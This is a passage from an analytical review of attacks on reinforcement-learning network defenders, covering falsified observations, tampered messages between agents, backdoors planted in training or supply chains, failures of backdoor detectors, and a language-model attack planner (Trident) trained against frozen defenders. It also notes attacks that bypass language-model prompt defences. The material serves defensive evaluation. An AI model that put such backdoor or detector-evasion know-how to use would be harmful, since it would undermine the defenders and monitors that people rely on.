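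The FARLAND argument is more convincing for an attacker that can rewrite all 52 bits. Rewriting them all would require control of the central log collector or the defender's machine, and an attacker with that much control could probably switch the defender off. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden for months might still prefer a defender that seemed to be working. Testers should therefore include direct tampering on compromised hosts, and treat tampering with the whole observation as a separate and much stronger threat.

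An attacker with root on a machine may also be able to block commands sent to it, so interference with the defender's actions is plausible. CAGE 2 includes a simple version of this, in which the Remove action fails once the attacker has root. Its Restore action always works, which assumes that the attacker cannot block the defender from reinstalling a machine.

The FARLAND experiment on indirect manipulation used a network of ten nodes. The attacker tried to steal valuable data, and the defender could isolate a host or move it to another network, including a fake one containing false data. For each host, the defender saw counts of events such as file transfers, logins, reconnaissance and failed requests. The defender received more reward for trapping the attacker in the fake network than for isolating it, and was penalised for moving innocent hosts. Some versions of the defender learned to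 let a conventional attacker steal the false data, and the best had an average reward close to 1.

The researchers then let the attacker mix in actions that normal users also perform. With the same learning algorithm and settings, the defender failed to learn a suitable policy, and the attacker stole the real data most of the time. This attacker did not touch a log or need to know the policy, so almost any intruder could attempt something similar. But the deception was already present while the defender trained, so the result shows that deception made the task harder to learn, not that it can fool a finished policy. The researchers also report this result for only one learning algorithm, so another kind of defender might have coped.

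### False readings during training

Han and colleagues studied direct tampering under a much tighter limit than an epsilon-ball. Their defender protects a critical server in a *software-defined network*, where a central program called the controller can reconfigure the whole network. They emulated a network of 100 nodes and 172 links in Mininet. The defender sees 272 bits, one per node showing whether it is compromised and one per link showing whether it is working. It can isolate and patch a node, reconnect one, move the critical server, or do nothing. Without tampering, the best policies preserved 92 of the 100 nodes in one set-up and 82 in the other.

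The attacker knew only 34 nodes in the first set-up and 51 in the second, and it had no access to the defender's policy. It trained a substitute defender on the part of the network it could see, and used the substitute to choose the most harmful false readings. At each training step it could report at most two clean nodes as compromised and two compromised nodes as clean, which changed at most four of 272 bits, or about 1.5 per cent. Under the strongest attack, the trained defender lost the critical server in almost every experiment.

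The substitute was trained with the DDQN algorithm, but the attack also worked against defenders trained with a different one, A3C. Han and colleagues concluded that keeping the policy secret is not an effective protection. Tests that give the attacker the defender's gradients may therefore be more realistic than they seem, because an attacker can sometimes approximate them. The attacker still has to know enough about the defender's inputs, actions and aims to build a useful substitute. Attacks were generally more effective in the set-up with 51 visible nodes, where the attacker knew more of the network.

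Other parts of the set-up favoured the attacker. It could falsify readings only for a short list of nodes, but Han and colleagues chose those nodes by running the attack without this restriction and seeing which ones it picked most often. A real attacker could not count on controlling the readings that mattered most. The false alarms also concerned nodes that the attacker had not compromised, so a foothold on one machine would not be enough to falsify their logs. Giving the attacker more clean nodes to choose from when raising false alarms made the attack stronger, whereas letting it hide more than two compromised nodes had no obvious effect. A real attacker might trigger some of the same alarms indirectly, by scanning the nodes.

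Timing is another obstacle, because the attacker had to falsify readings throughout training. Developers usually train defenders in simulators, where an outside intruder can't falsify the readings. The attack becomes more plausible if the defender keeps learning after deployment or if the attacker can reach the training system.

Han and colleagues also proposed a defence called *inversion*. The attacker picks false readings that make the defender's best action look worse, so the defender searches for changes that make its preferred action look better and trains on the corrected observation. The defender does not need to know which nodes the attacker can see. Against the strongest attack, inversion reduced the share of experiments in which the critical server was compromised from almost 100 per cent to less than 30 per cent on average. It helped even when the defender guessed the wrong number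 of false readings, and usually did no harm when there was no attack. It slowed training considerably, because the defender had to check every node. Han and colleagues tested inversion against the attack it was designed to undo, so the 30 per cent figure may not hold for an attacker that anticipates the correction.

### Messages between defenders

If a team of defending agents rely on each other's messages, an attacker can target those messages too. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, studied an attacker that changes the messages one agent receives. The attacker knows the agents' weights and uses gradients to decide which agent to attack, which messages to change, and when. It must keep each change small. Earlier attacks usually tried to make the agent choose any action other than its preferred one. Because many actions can work equally well, Standen and colleagues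 instead pushed the agent towards actions it rated as bad.

Standen and colleagues ran 30 scenarios in five environments: a simple navigation game, two versions of a pursuit game and two versions of a traffic junction. Their attack did the most damage in half of the scenarios, where it improved on earlier attacks by 42 per cent on average, but earlier attacks did better in others. Some teams scored higher under attack, which Standen and colleagues took as a sign that those agents were not as well trained as their method assumes. Pushing a poor policy away from its preferred actions can accidentally improve its score.

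None of the five environments involves network defence, so the 42 per cent is not direct evidence about a team like the one in CAGE 4. Standen and colleagues chose a strong attacker to explore the worst case. On a network, by the FARLAND argument, encryption and authentication should stop an outsider from altering messages in transit. An attacker that takes over the machine running one of the defenders is harder to stop, because it can send false messages under that defender's identity. It controls everything that one agent sends, but it does not automatically know the other agents' weights. A test for network defence should give the attacker one compromised sender and let it learn from experience which false messages do harm.

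### Backdoors

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a policy. The policy acts normally until a chosen pattern, called the trigger, appears in its observation, and then takes an action the attacker selected. Ordinary test episodes do not contain the trigger, so a defender can score well on a benchmark and still have a backdoor.

Rathbun and colleagues tested backdoors on CAGE 2 itself, with "do nothing" as the chosen action. Their attacker could read the defender's training episodes and edit a small fraction of the stored data before the learning algorithm used it. The edits gave the defender false evidence that doing nothing led to good results when the trigger was present. They compared their attack, Q-Incept, with two earlier ones. The success rate is the probability that the trained defender does nothing when it sees the trigger:

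| Attack | 0.5% of training steps altered | 1% of training steps altered |
|---|---|---|
| Q-Incept | 30.61% | 93.21% |
| SleeperNets | 0.00% | 0.06% |
| TrojDRL | 0.00% | 5.64% |

These are averages over five training runs, and the standard deviation for Q-Incept is about 15 percentage points at both levels. SleeperNets did poorly here, although the same group had reported universal success in *SleeperNets* (2024) with less than 0.05 per cent of the training data altered. The original attack could insert rewards far outside the normal range, but Rathbun and colleagues restricted all three attacks to rewards within the range seen so far, since many training programs clip rewards and a simple check would detect extreme ones. A developer who tested CAGE 2 only with the older attacks under this restriction would have wrongly concluded that it was almost immune to backdoors.

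CAGE 2 was still one of the two hardest of the seven environments to attack. Rathbun and colleagues suspect this is partly because it has many actions and doing nothing is never the best choice. The success rate also does not measure damage to the network. A defender that does nothing for one step may lose little, so the attacker would probably have to keep the trigger present throughout the attack.

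Producing the trigger is also difficult, because an attacker with one foothold can falsify only four bits. *BACKDOORL* (2021) describes a trigger for competitive games that might avoid this problem, a sequence of moves by the opponent. A network attacker could in principle use a distinctive series of scans or logins instead. The defender's sensors would report these accurately, so the attacker would not need to falsify the logs, but would still have to alter the training.

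In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) asked whether an attacker needs access to the victim's training system. They considered two attacks on the software supply chain. In TrojanentRL, the attacker compromises a library component that stores experience during training, so every policy trained with it has a backdoor. In InfrectroRL, the attacker alters the weights of a trained policy before the user downloads it, and needs no training data. Malicious software packages have reached machine-learning developers before, so an attacker could plausibly get this kind of access.

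Both attacks were tested on six Atari games. With InfrectroRL, the agents took the attacker's chosen action more than 99 per cent of the time when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, they kept between 85 and 100 per cent of their normal performance. TrojanentRL was much less consistent, with success rates from 23 to 100 per cent.

Vyas and colleagues then applied two existing defences, SHINE and BIRD, to agents with backdoors from InfrectroRL and the older TrojDRL. The mean scores were:

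| Game | TrojDRL after SHINE | InfrectroRL after SHINE | TrojDRL after BIRD | InfrectroRL after BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | −20.4 | 20.0 | −19.9 |
| Breakout | 330 | 5 | 275 | 16.9 |
| Space Invaders | 545 | 190 | 548 | 263.5 |

Both defences worked against TrojDRL, but agents with the newer backdoor still lost almost every point in Pong. Vyas and colleagues attribute this failure to the defences' focus on finding triggers in the observations. Rathbun and colleagues make the related criticism that an attacker can design a trigger to evade a particular detector.

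Vyas and colleagues claim that TrojanentRL completely resists defences that retrain the agent, but they did not establish this by running those defences. The claim assumes that the user retrains with the same compromised component. Replacing the component with a clean copy before retraining would remove the source of the backdoor, if the user knew which component to replace. Vyas and colleagues recommend checking where software and models come from, verifying that nobody has altered them, and monitoring agents while they run.

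The doctoral thesis *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vyas, 2025) develops the last idea. Its monitor, Neural Watchdog, checks for unusual activity inside the policy's neural network instead of searching the observation for a trigger. In MiniGrid, a set of simple grid-world games, the best of nine classifiers scored 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect detection. The thesis leaves network defence to future work. A defending agent's internal activity may also look unusual when it meets a genuine but unfamiliar attack, and a monitor that shut the agent down then would help the attacker.

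## What happens when the defender meets an unfamiliar attacker?

The simplest way to test a defender against new tactics is to train it against one scripted attacker and score it against another. The second attacker needs no more access than an ordinary intruder and has no information about the defender. Unlike an optimised attacker, it can therefore hit the defender's weak points only by accident.

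### Swapping B-line and Meander

McFadden and colleagues ran this test in MiniCAGE. They trained one defender against B-line, one against Meander and one against a mixture of the two, using PPO and the same small neural network each time. The table gives the mean returns, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets:

| Trained against | Tested on B-line | Tested on Meander | Tested on the mixture |
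|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 (−20.9 to −17.2) | −104.1 (−120.7 to −87.6) | −61.4 (−70.5 to −52.3) |
| Meander | −79.0 (−97.2 to −60.9) | −61.0 (−74.7 to −47.3) | −70.2 (−83.5 to −56.9) |
| Mixture | −40.2 (−47.1 to −33.4) | −79.2 (−86.5 to −71.9) | −60.2 (−65.8 to −54.7) |

The defender trained on B-line lost more than five times as much against Meander as against B-line, and the two intervals are so far apart that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The last column adds little, because each figure in it is within a point of the average of the other two figures in its row.

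Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied two of the best CAGE 2 defenders step by step in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*. Their findings suggest why changing the attacker does so much harm. B-line rarely takes over user machines, whereas Meander spends its early steps on them, so a defender trained only on B-line has little chance to learn how to clear an infected user subnet.

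However, these machines cannot account for the whole loss. Even if Meander held the four other user machines for all 100 steps of the longest CAGE 2 episode, the defender would lose only 40 points from them. The actual difference was 85 points, so Meander probably also got further into the servers or caused many more Restores.

### A harder task or an unprepared defender?

Meander may simply be harder to stop than B-line, so the fall does not by itself show that the defender overfitted to its training attacker. One way to check is to train a second defender of the same design on the new attacker. The fall then splits into two parts:

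fall = [J(old defender, old attacker) − J(new defender, new attacker)] + [J(new defender, new attacker) − J(old defender, new attacker)]

Here the old defender trained on the old attacker and the new defender trained on the new one. The first bracket measures how much harder the new attacker is for a defender that has prepared for it. The second measures what the old defender loses by being unprepared. The MiniCAGE results give:

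| Change of attacker | Total fall | Harder task | Lack of preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| From B-line to Meander | 85.1 | 42.0 | 43.1 |
| From Meander to B-line | 18.0 | −42.0 | 60.0 |

When the defender trained on B-line met Meander, about half of the fall in its score came from Meander being harder for this kind of defender, and the other half from the defender's lack of preparation. The defender trained on Meander lost only 18 points when it met B-line, but that figure is misleadingly small because B-line was an easier opponent, and a defender trained for it scored 60 points higher. The total fall is therefore an unreliable measure of how brittle a policy is, since it also depends on how difficult the new attacker is.

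The split depends on how good the second defender is, and −61.0 is a poor return for a defender trained on Meander. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) tested a much stronger CAGE 2 defender called KEEP, which represents the network as a graph. KEEP scored −14.9 against B-line and −16.8 against Meander. These figures come from the original simulator, so they are not strictly comparable with the MiniCAGE ones, but they suggest that Meander is only slightly harder than B-line for a well-trained defender. Some of the 42 points of apparent difficulty may reflect how badly the small network learned to handle Meander.

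Changes that leave the task equally hard avoid this problem. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk and colleagues, 2022) investigated how well learned defenders generalise beyond the challenge they trained on. According to Potteiger and colleagues, the study found that even minor changes to the network, such as listing its nodes in a different order or altering the connections, could significantly worsen a defender's performance. Altering the connections might help the attacker, but reordering the list should not, so if the score falls after reordering alone, the policy has probably tied its responses to positions in the list rather than to what is happening on each host.

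### Training against several attackers

An obvious remedy is to train against more than one attacker. In MiniCAGE, the defender trained on a mixture of attackers scored −79.2 against Meander, about 25 points better than the defender trained only on B-line. But it scored worse against both B-line and Meander than the defender trained only on that attacker, by 21 and 18 points respectively.

McFadden and colleagues conclude that training against a mixture of the two attackers mitigates the damage. On average it does, but the benefit depends on the comparison. If we judge each defender by the worse of its results against the two scripts, the mixture defender scores −79.2, no better than the Meander defender's −79.0. When tested on the mixture, it beats the B-line defender by only 1.2 points, which is well within the uncertainty. It had also already trained against both attackers in the test,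 an advantage that a deployed defender would lack. Finding out whether mixed training helps against unfamiliar attackers would require testing against a third attacker held out of training.

The performance lost by training against a mix of attackers also varies. Potteiger and colleagues' KEEP, a single policy meant to handle both scripted attackers, did well against both. The MiniCAGE defender may have lost performance because its network was too small, or its training too short, to learn both tasks.

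Several CAGE 2 entries used specialist policies with a selector, which avoids the compromise that training one policy on a mixture of attackers can require. *Beyond CAGE* describes the winner of the first CAGE challenge, which had one policy for B-line, another for Meander, and a third that chose between them. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the winner's mean returns over 100 steps as −8.09 against B-line and −4.58 against Meander. The specialists had trained against these same attackers.

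The CAGE 2 defenders also seem to adjust closely to the attackers they know. Claypoole and colleagues found that the two defenders they studied did nothing at almost every step against the Sleep attacker, which earns a perfect score, but never chose to do nothing against the other two attackers. If an intruder waited before starting, these defenders might at first mistake it for Sleep, and it is unclear how quickly they would recover.

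### A more focused attacker in CAGE 4

CAGE 4 has only one standard attacker, the finite-state machine described earlier, and its public leaderboard ranks defenders by their scores against it. However, Rice and colleagues note that in a 2025 paper the organisers also tested the best defender from each of the top four teams against stealthy and aggressive attackers, among other changes to the environment.

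Rice and colleagues then wrote an attacker of their own. It has the same actions and the same access as the standard one, and they set its probabilities by hand, without any search or learning. They changed six of the eight rows in the standard attacker's table:

| Attacker's progress on the chosen host | Standard attacker | Impact-focused attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the host, subnet not searched | search 50%, noisy scan 25%, quiet scan 25% | search 30%, noisy scan 50%, quiet scan 20% |
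| Has scanned it, subnet not searched | search 25%, check for decoys 25%, exploit 50% | search 10%, check for decoys 10%, exploit 80% |
| Has scanned it, subnet searched | check for decoys 25%, exploit 75% | check for decoys 20%, exploit 80% |
| Has user access, subnet not searched | search 50%, raise privileges 50% | search 10%, raise privileges 90% |
| Has root, subnet not searched | search 50%, disrupt 25%, degrade 25% | search 5%, disrupt 55%, degrade 40% |
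| Has root, subnet searched | disrupt 50%, degrade 50% | disrupt 55%, degrade 45% |

They also changed how the attacker picks its next host. The standard attacker picks at random, so it often gains root on a server and then moves to another machine. The impact-focused attacker puts 64 per cent of the weight on hosts where it already has root, so it keeps returning to them and spends its time there on the two actions that directly cost the defenders points. An intruder trying to stop an organisation from working would probably behave more like this than like the standard attacker.

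Rice and colleagues tested KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two CAGE 4 defenders with public code and trained weights. KEEP uses a graph network, as in CAGE 2, and H-MARL Expert divides its decisions among several sub-policies. When a new attacker replaced the standard one on the same 100 environment seeds, KEEP's mean return fell from −187.32 to −1,115.65 and H-MARL Expert's from −136.43 to −842.76, so each lost about six times as much. These falls are far too large to be sampling noise, since the standard error of KEEP's score against the new attacker is about 32 points. Both defenders still did much better than no defence, which scores −6,592.68 even against the standard attacker.

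For KEEP, Rice and colleagues also tried the changes separately and in steps:

| Attacker | KEEP's mean return |
|---|---|
| Standard | −187.32 |
| Six rows changed, next host picked at random | −316.62 |
| Six rows changed, 4% preference for hosts held at root | −325.11 |
| Six rows changed, 16% preference | −539.17 |
| Six rows changed, 32% preference | −773.08 |
| Six rows changed, 48% preference | −928.16 |
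| Six rows changed, 64% preference | −1,115.65 |

The new rows lowered KEEP's score by about 129 points, and the preference for hosts already held lowered it by another 799. Attacking faster did much less harm than returning to the same hosts. However, the two changes may reinforce each other, and none of the steps tested an attacker with the preference alone.

Unfamiliar attackers were not necessarily dangerous. KEEP also faced eight other scripted attackers, all from the *Trident* framework, and scored between −98.52 and −205.66. Seven of them did less damage than the standard attacker, although KEEP had not been designed around any of the eight. A tester who used only these eight would have reported a worst score of about −206 and might have called KEEP robust. A score against new attackers is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless at least some of them pursue the attacker's goal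 efficiently.

### Could any defender have done better?

Two quite different defenders both lost about six times as much against the impact-focused attacker, so it may simply be more destructive against any defender. But both defenders come from a challenge with one standard attacker, so they may share the same weakness. Rice and colleagues ran several controls that help distinguish these explanations.

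The first control is a simple rule that uses the true state of the network to restore any compromised host, at most once every 30 steps per host. Against the impact-focused attacker it scored −274.88, about a quarter of KEEP's loss, so this attacker does not force every defender into a loss of 1,100 points. The rule used about as many Restores as KEEP, 73.8 per episode compared with 74.0, so its advantage came from restoring the right hosts at the right time.

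Rice and colleagues also used a similar rule as a supervisor for the learned defenders. When an agent was free to act, the supervisor could order it to restore a host that really was compromised, with at least 32 steps between orders to the same agent. The mean returns were:

| Defender | Standard attacker | Impact-focused attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP alone | −187.32 | −1,115.65 |
| KEEP with supervisor | −174.83 | −490.72 |
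| H-MARL Expert alone | −136.43 | −842.76 |
| H-MARL Expert with supervisor | −133.09 | −427.96 |

The supervisor made little difference against the standard attacker, but against the impact-focused one it raised KEEP's score by about 625 points and H-MARL Expert's by about 415. Both defenders had been leaving hosts under the attacker's control, but the standard attacker seldom exploited those hosts enough to matter.

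Poor decisions by the learned policies explain only part of the 841-point gap between KEEP and the rule, because the rule also uses information that no real defender has. Rice and colleagues kept a running list of the hosts that had appeared in alerts since they were last cleaned. In a supervised KEEP run against the impact-focused attacker, a host on the list was compromised only 27.9 per cent of the time, compared with 20.1 per cent for all the hosts the defenders protected. A defender that relies on such alerts could not match the rule even with an excellent policy.

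A fairer control would be a defender that sees the same alerts as KEEP but trains on the new attacker. Rice and colleagues came close to this by training the released version of KEEP further against the impact-focused attacker. Three runs improved its score by averages of 25.5, 72.4 and 109.3 points. The best run recovered only about 12 per cent of the 928 points that KEEP had lost. Taken alone, this result suggests that the attacker is hard for KEEP whether or not KEEP has trained against it.

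Further training is an unreliable control, though. When Rice and colleagues repeated the training with the 32 per cent version of the attacker, one run gained 69.8 points and the other two lost 52.1 and 124.2. Two of the three runs made KEEP worse at defending against the attacker it was training on, so the training may have missed a better policy. Several runs of training from scratch on the impact-focused attacker would be more informative. Running the perfect-information rule against the standard attacker would also help, because the difference between its scores against the two attackers would show how much harder the new one is for a defender that never misses a compromise.

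The experiment, which comes from a single preprint, shows that a small, plausible change in the attacker can multiply both defenders' losses by six. It doesn't show how much of that loss a better policy could have avoided with the same alerts.

### When the attacker gains new abilities

Retraining worked much better in the CAGE 2 experiments that Potteiger and colleagues reported in an October 2026 preprint. They gave the attacker two new actions. One floods a machine's services with traffic, which may distract the defender but meanwhile stops the attacker from making progress on that machine. The other is a stealthy exploit, which the defender's routine monitoring detects 10 per cent of the time instead of 95 per cent.

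No existing script used these actions, so Potteiger and colleagues trained an attacker to use them. They rewarded it through a *behaviour tree*, a structure that divides a task into stages and tracks which of them are complete. With both new actions available, the attacker first earned rewards for flooding at least three machines. It then earned more for reaching the enterprise servers, taking the operational server, and continuing to disrupt it. Because this attacker trained against KEEP itself, it is an optimised attacker as well as an unfamiliar one. They then retrained KEEP against a combination of the learned attacker, B-line and Meander:

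| New actions | Original KEEP against the learned attacker | Retrained KEEP against the same attacker | Retrained KEEP against B-line | Retrained KEEP against Meander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42.1 | −35.9 | −17.8 | −21.1 |
| Flooding | −392.4 | −21.3 | −19.1 | −21.5 |
| Stealthy exploit | −757.5 | −55.2 | −24.9 | −21.7 |
| Both | −894.1 | −39.7 | −21.2 | −18.8 |

With both actions available, the attacker disrupted the operational server on 63 per cent of steps against the original KEEP and on almost none against the retrained one. The retrained KEEP scored between 2 and 10 points lower against the two scripts. The network could still be defended against the new actions, even when the attacker could hide most of its exploits. Most of the original loss occurred because KEEP was unprepared for this attacker.

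KEEP probably adapted to the new actions less well in general than its recovery suggests. The learned attacker had been trained only against the original KEEP, so it might have done badly against almost any defender that behaved differently. As with the repaired Go programs, a fair test would need a new attacker trained against the retrained KEEP.

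## What happens when the attacker is optimised against the defender?

A more demanding test is to freeze a defender's policy and train an attacker to do as much damage as possible against it. Potteiger and colleagues did this in CAGE 2 with an attacker that had new abilities. Other researchers have trained attackers limited to the simulator's ordinary actions, so any extra damage comes from using those actions better.

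### What a failed attack shows

A defender's worst-case return is the minimum over all permitted attackers, so its score against any one of them is only an upper limit on that minimum. A failed attack may just mean that the search was poor, and it is more reassuring if the search was likely to find any weakness that existed. Suppose a tester thinks a defender is equally likely to have a serious weakness or none. If the search would find a serious weakness 90 per cent of the time, a failed search raises the probability that the defender is sound from 50 to 91 per cent. If the search would find it only 20 per cent of the time, the probability rises to just 56 per cent. Testers rarely know this detection rate, but they can check whether their attack succeeds in cases where it should.

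Failed attacks have made some image classifiers look more robust than they were. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine published defences. Seven worked largely by making the network's gradients useless to an attacker, for example by adding a random or non-differentiable processing step. Standard attacks follow the gradient, so they failed, although small changes to the image could still fool the classifier. Athalye and colleagues replaced non-differentiable steps with smooth approximations or averaged over the randomness. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially. They also listed signs that an attack is failing because the gradients are unusable. For instance, a multi-step attack may do worse than a single-step one, or an attacker allowed to change the image without limit may still not succeed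 every time.

An adaptive attack is one designed around a particular defence. Developers began to test their defences this way, but often not well enough. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke 13 defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same problem in language models. They bypassed 12 defences against malicious prompts, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. In the original evaluations of most of these defences, attackers had success rates near zero.

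### Training a language model to plan attacks

*Trident*, a preprint from August 2026, applies the idea to network defenders. Its attacker consists of three language models. The first summarises the logs of earlier attacks, the second, called the planner, uses the summary to propose a strategy, and the third turns the strategy into a program that runs against the defender for a whole episode. Only the planner learns, and it is small by current standards, with seven billion parameters.

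The planner makes one decision per episode and leaves the individual steps to the program. In CAGE 4, the program can change three parts of the standard finite-state attacker: its table of action probabilities, its weights for choosing the next host, and its handling of new observations. The standard attacker's code still carries out the actions. In CyberWheel, the program replaces only the rule for choosing targets.

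For each summary, the planner proposes eight strategies, and each one runs against the frozen defender and earns a reward. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares them with one another:

advantage of a strategy = (its reward − mean reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

The planner then becomes more likely to propose strategies with a positive advantage and less likely to propose the others.

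The attacker's reward counts events in its own logs, rather than simply reversing the sign of the defender's return. In CAGE 4, gaining root on a host earns 0.3, disrupting operations 0.2, gaining user access 0.1 and scanning 0.05. Speed earns a bonus, and failed exploits and invalid actions incur penalties. This is realistic, because an intruder can see what it has achieved but not the defender's score. The reward also had a strong negative correlation with the defenders' returns, between −0.87 and −0.94 in CAGE 4. However, the listed weights include nothing for degrading services or provoking needless Restores, both of which lower the defenders' scores. The planner therefore had no direct incentive to look for attacks that relied on them.

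CyberWheel shows how a badly chosen attacker reward can spoil the test by making the defender look better. The defender earns points when the attacker hits a decoy. At first the attacker had no penalty for hitting decoys, so it learned to hit them repeatedly, and both sides' rewards rose together. When the researchers added a penalty, the attacker learned to avoid decoys.

The attacker cannot read the defender's weights or the true state of the network, but it gets a great deal of practice. By the point at which the researchers scored it in CAGE 4, it had played

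150 training steps × 2 summaries × 8 strategies = 2,400 episodes

against the same frozen defender. An intruder could hardly break into a live network 2,400 times without anyone changing the defence. It could practise privately if it had a copy of the defender, and the weights of KEEP and H-MARL Expert are public.

### The scores

The researchers trained a separate planner for each of five defenders. They scored the four CAGE 4 defenders over 500 episodes and the CyberWheel defender over 188, in three independent runs. The KEEP defender is a retrained copy. HMARL4 is another version of H-MARL, and MARL is a simpler team in which each agent learns from its own observations. The CyberWheel defender can have a positive return because it earns points for decoys.

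The researchers compared their trained planner with the scripted attacker and with the same planner before training. They also trained a conventional attacker with PPO, which chose its actions step by step. The mean returns were:

| Defender | Scripted attacker | PPO-trained attacker | Untrained planner | Trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP, retrained | −202.34 | −311.11 | −498.74 | −2,083.68 |
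| H-MARL Expert | −132.63 | −271.88 | −598.09 | −849.85 |
| HMARL4 | −940.87 | −314.52 | −1,701.01 | −2,241.72 |
| MARL | −171.09 | −262.13 | −435.84 | −1,716.73 |
| CyberWheel defender | 4,574.59 | −66.35 | 2,107.84 | 35.70 |

The trained planner did the most harm to all four CAGE 4 defenders. Its results varied little by comparison across its three runs, with standard deviations between 6 and 195 points. These defenders' worst-case returns are much lower than their benchmark scores indicate.

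The researchers also tried GPT-4o as the planner, without training it. It did less harm than the small untrained model in all four CAGE 4 tests, and they attribute this to having developed their prompts around the small model. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence of what current models could do as planners.

### What does 628 per cent measure?

*Trident* summarises the CAGE 4 results as an average performance loss of 628 per cent. For each defender, the percentage is

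100 × (scripted return − return against the trained planner) / size of the scripted return

For KEEP this gives 100 × (−202.34 + 2,083.68) / 202.34 = 930 per cent. The calculation is correct, but the percentages are a poor guide to which defender lost most. The last column below instead divides each loss by the distance between the defender's scripted return and −6,592.68, which is what Rice and colleagues measured with no defence at all:

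| Defender | Points lost | Loss relative to scripted return | Share of the distance to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP, retrained | 1,881 | 930% | 29% |
| H-MARL Expert | 717 | 541% | 11% |
| HMARL4 | 1,301 | 138% | 23% |
| MARL | 1,546 | 903% | 24% |
| Average | 1,361 | 628% | 22% |

HMARL4 lost nearly twice as many points as H-MARL Expert, but its percentage loss is only about a quarter as large because it started from a much worse score, and its loss is therefore divided by a larger number. The better a defender does against the script, the larger its percentage loss from the same loss in points. The result also depends on the order of averaging: if we average the four returns before calculating the percentage, we get 376 per cent instead of 628.

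The percentages also depend on where zero falls on the simulator's scoring scale. If every defender were given 1,000 extra points at the start of each episode, the attacks and the damage would not change. But HMARL4's loss would become 2,200 per cent of its scripted return, the highest of the four, while H-MARL Expert's would fall to 83 per cent.

The share of the distance to the no-defence score avoids this problem, but it is only a rough guide. The no-defence score was measured against the standard attacker, and a stronger attacker would probably do more damage to an undefended network. Points also combine different kinds of harm, so a count of disrupted servers or lost working hours would be more informative.

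In CyberWheel, the trained attack planner cut the defender's reward by 99 per cent. The defender earns points from decoys, so an attacker can lower the defender's score by avoiding them, without doing more damage to real servers. The drop in reward therefore doesn't measure how much damage increased.

### An optimised attacker that did less harm than a script

Against HMARL4, the PPO-trained attacker did much less harm than the scripted one, with a return of −314.52 compared with −940.87. Taken at face value, these results suggest that HMARL4 copes better with an attacker trained to beat it than with one that follows fixed rules.

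A true best response can't do less harm than an attacker already within the threat model. The PPO attacker had the same actions as the script and kept the script's record of how far it had got on each host, so it could in principle have copied the script closely and done about as much harm. It did less, which shows that its training went badly. Similarly, in tests of image classifiers, there is a problem if a weak one-step attack beats a multi-step one.

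Lack of training is an unlikely explanation, because the PPO attacker had 4 million simulator steps and the planner had 1.2 million. A more likely cause is the long list of action and host combinations it had to choose from. The program turned every invalid choice into doing nothing. The PPO attacker's results against the four CAGE 4 defenders all fall between −262 and −315, whereas the scripted results range from −133 to −941. It may have learned roughly the same mild behaviour against every defender.

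In CyberWheel, the defender's return fell to −66.35 against the PPO attacker, compared with 35.70 against the trained planner. Neither method is reliably stronger, so a tester should use several attack methods and take the lowest return for each defender. Averages across defenders can hide a failed search. In CAGE 4, the PPO attacker's average degradation of 36 per cent includes −67 per cent for HMARL4.

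Even the trained planner's scores understate the worst case. In one experiment, the researchers removed the step in which the third language model repairs faulty programs, then trained three attackers against H-MARL Expert. The defender scored −646.04, −741.14 and −1,358.14 against them. The last score is more than 500 points below the headline figure of −849.85. The researchers treated it as an outlier and kept the repair step because it made training more consistent. That is sensible when choosing a training method, but a worst-case estimate should use the most damaging attacker found, even if training rarely produces one like it. Choosing the most damaging attacker also favours lucky results, so the tester should score it again on fresh episodes.

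### Adaptation or a better goal?

Rice and colleagues' hand-written, impact-focused attacker did almost as much harm to H-MARL Expert as the trained planner, though it was simpler and used no information about the defender's particular weaknesses. It reduced the defender's return to −842.76, compared with the planner's average of −849.85. When Rice and colleagues repeated their test with different random draws in the defender's policy, the return averaged −883.09 over six repetitions.

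The trained planner has practised against a particular defender, which the standard script has not. Its reward also encourages it to gain root access and disrupt operations, whereas the script often searches for more hosts instead. The published example of its CAGE 4 strategy gives hosts held at root three times the weight of hosts it has only found or scanned. Rice and colleagues made the same kind of change in priorities by hand, and it accounted for most of the extra damage to KEEP. This change could help an attacker against almost any defender.

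The untrained planner gives some idea of how much the practice added. It used the same model and prompts but had not learned from attacking the defender:

| Defender | Points lost to the untrained planner | Further points lost after training |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP, retrained | 296 | 1,585 |
| H-MARL Expert | 465 | 252 |
| HMARL4 | 760 | 541 |
| MARL | 265 | 1,281 |
| CyberWheel defender | 2,467 | 2,072 |

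The untrained planner already caused about two thirds of H-MARL Expert's loss. Training accounted for most of the damage to KEEP and MARL, so it clearly made the planner a better attacker. The split is approximate because the untrained planner's scores exclude failed programs, while the trained planner's include them. The untrained planner also saw logs of earlier attacks on a learned defender, so it had some information to work from.

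Even the damage added by training is not necessarily adaptation to one defender. Practice could have taught the planner general skills, such as returning to valuable hosts. To separate the two, a tester could run each attacker against defenders it has never met:

effect of targeting = J(defender, attacker trained on another defender) − J(defender, attacker trained on this one)

If an attacker does about as much damage against other defenders as against the one it trained on, it learned skills that work on any defender. If it does much more damage against the one it trained on, it found a weakness particular to that defender. Four CAGE 4 defenders, with an attacker trained on each, give 16 possible pairings. *Trident* reports only the four in which an attacker faces the defender it trained on. Its results are therefore good evidence that the standard scripted attacker is too weak a test, but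 much weaker evidence that an attacker has to adapt to a particular defender to cause this much damage.

### A system that withstood its best-responding attacker

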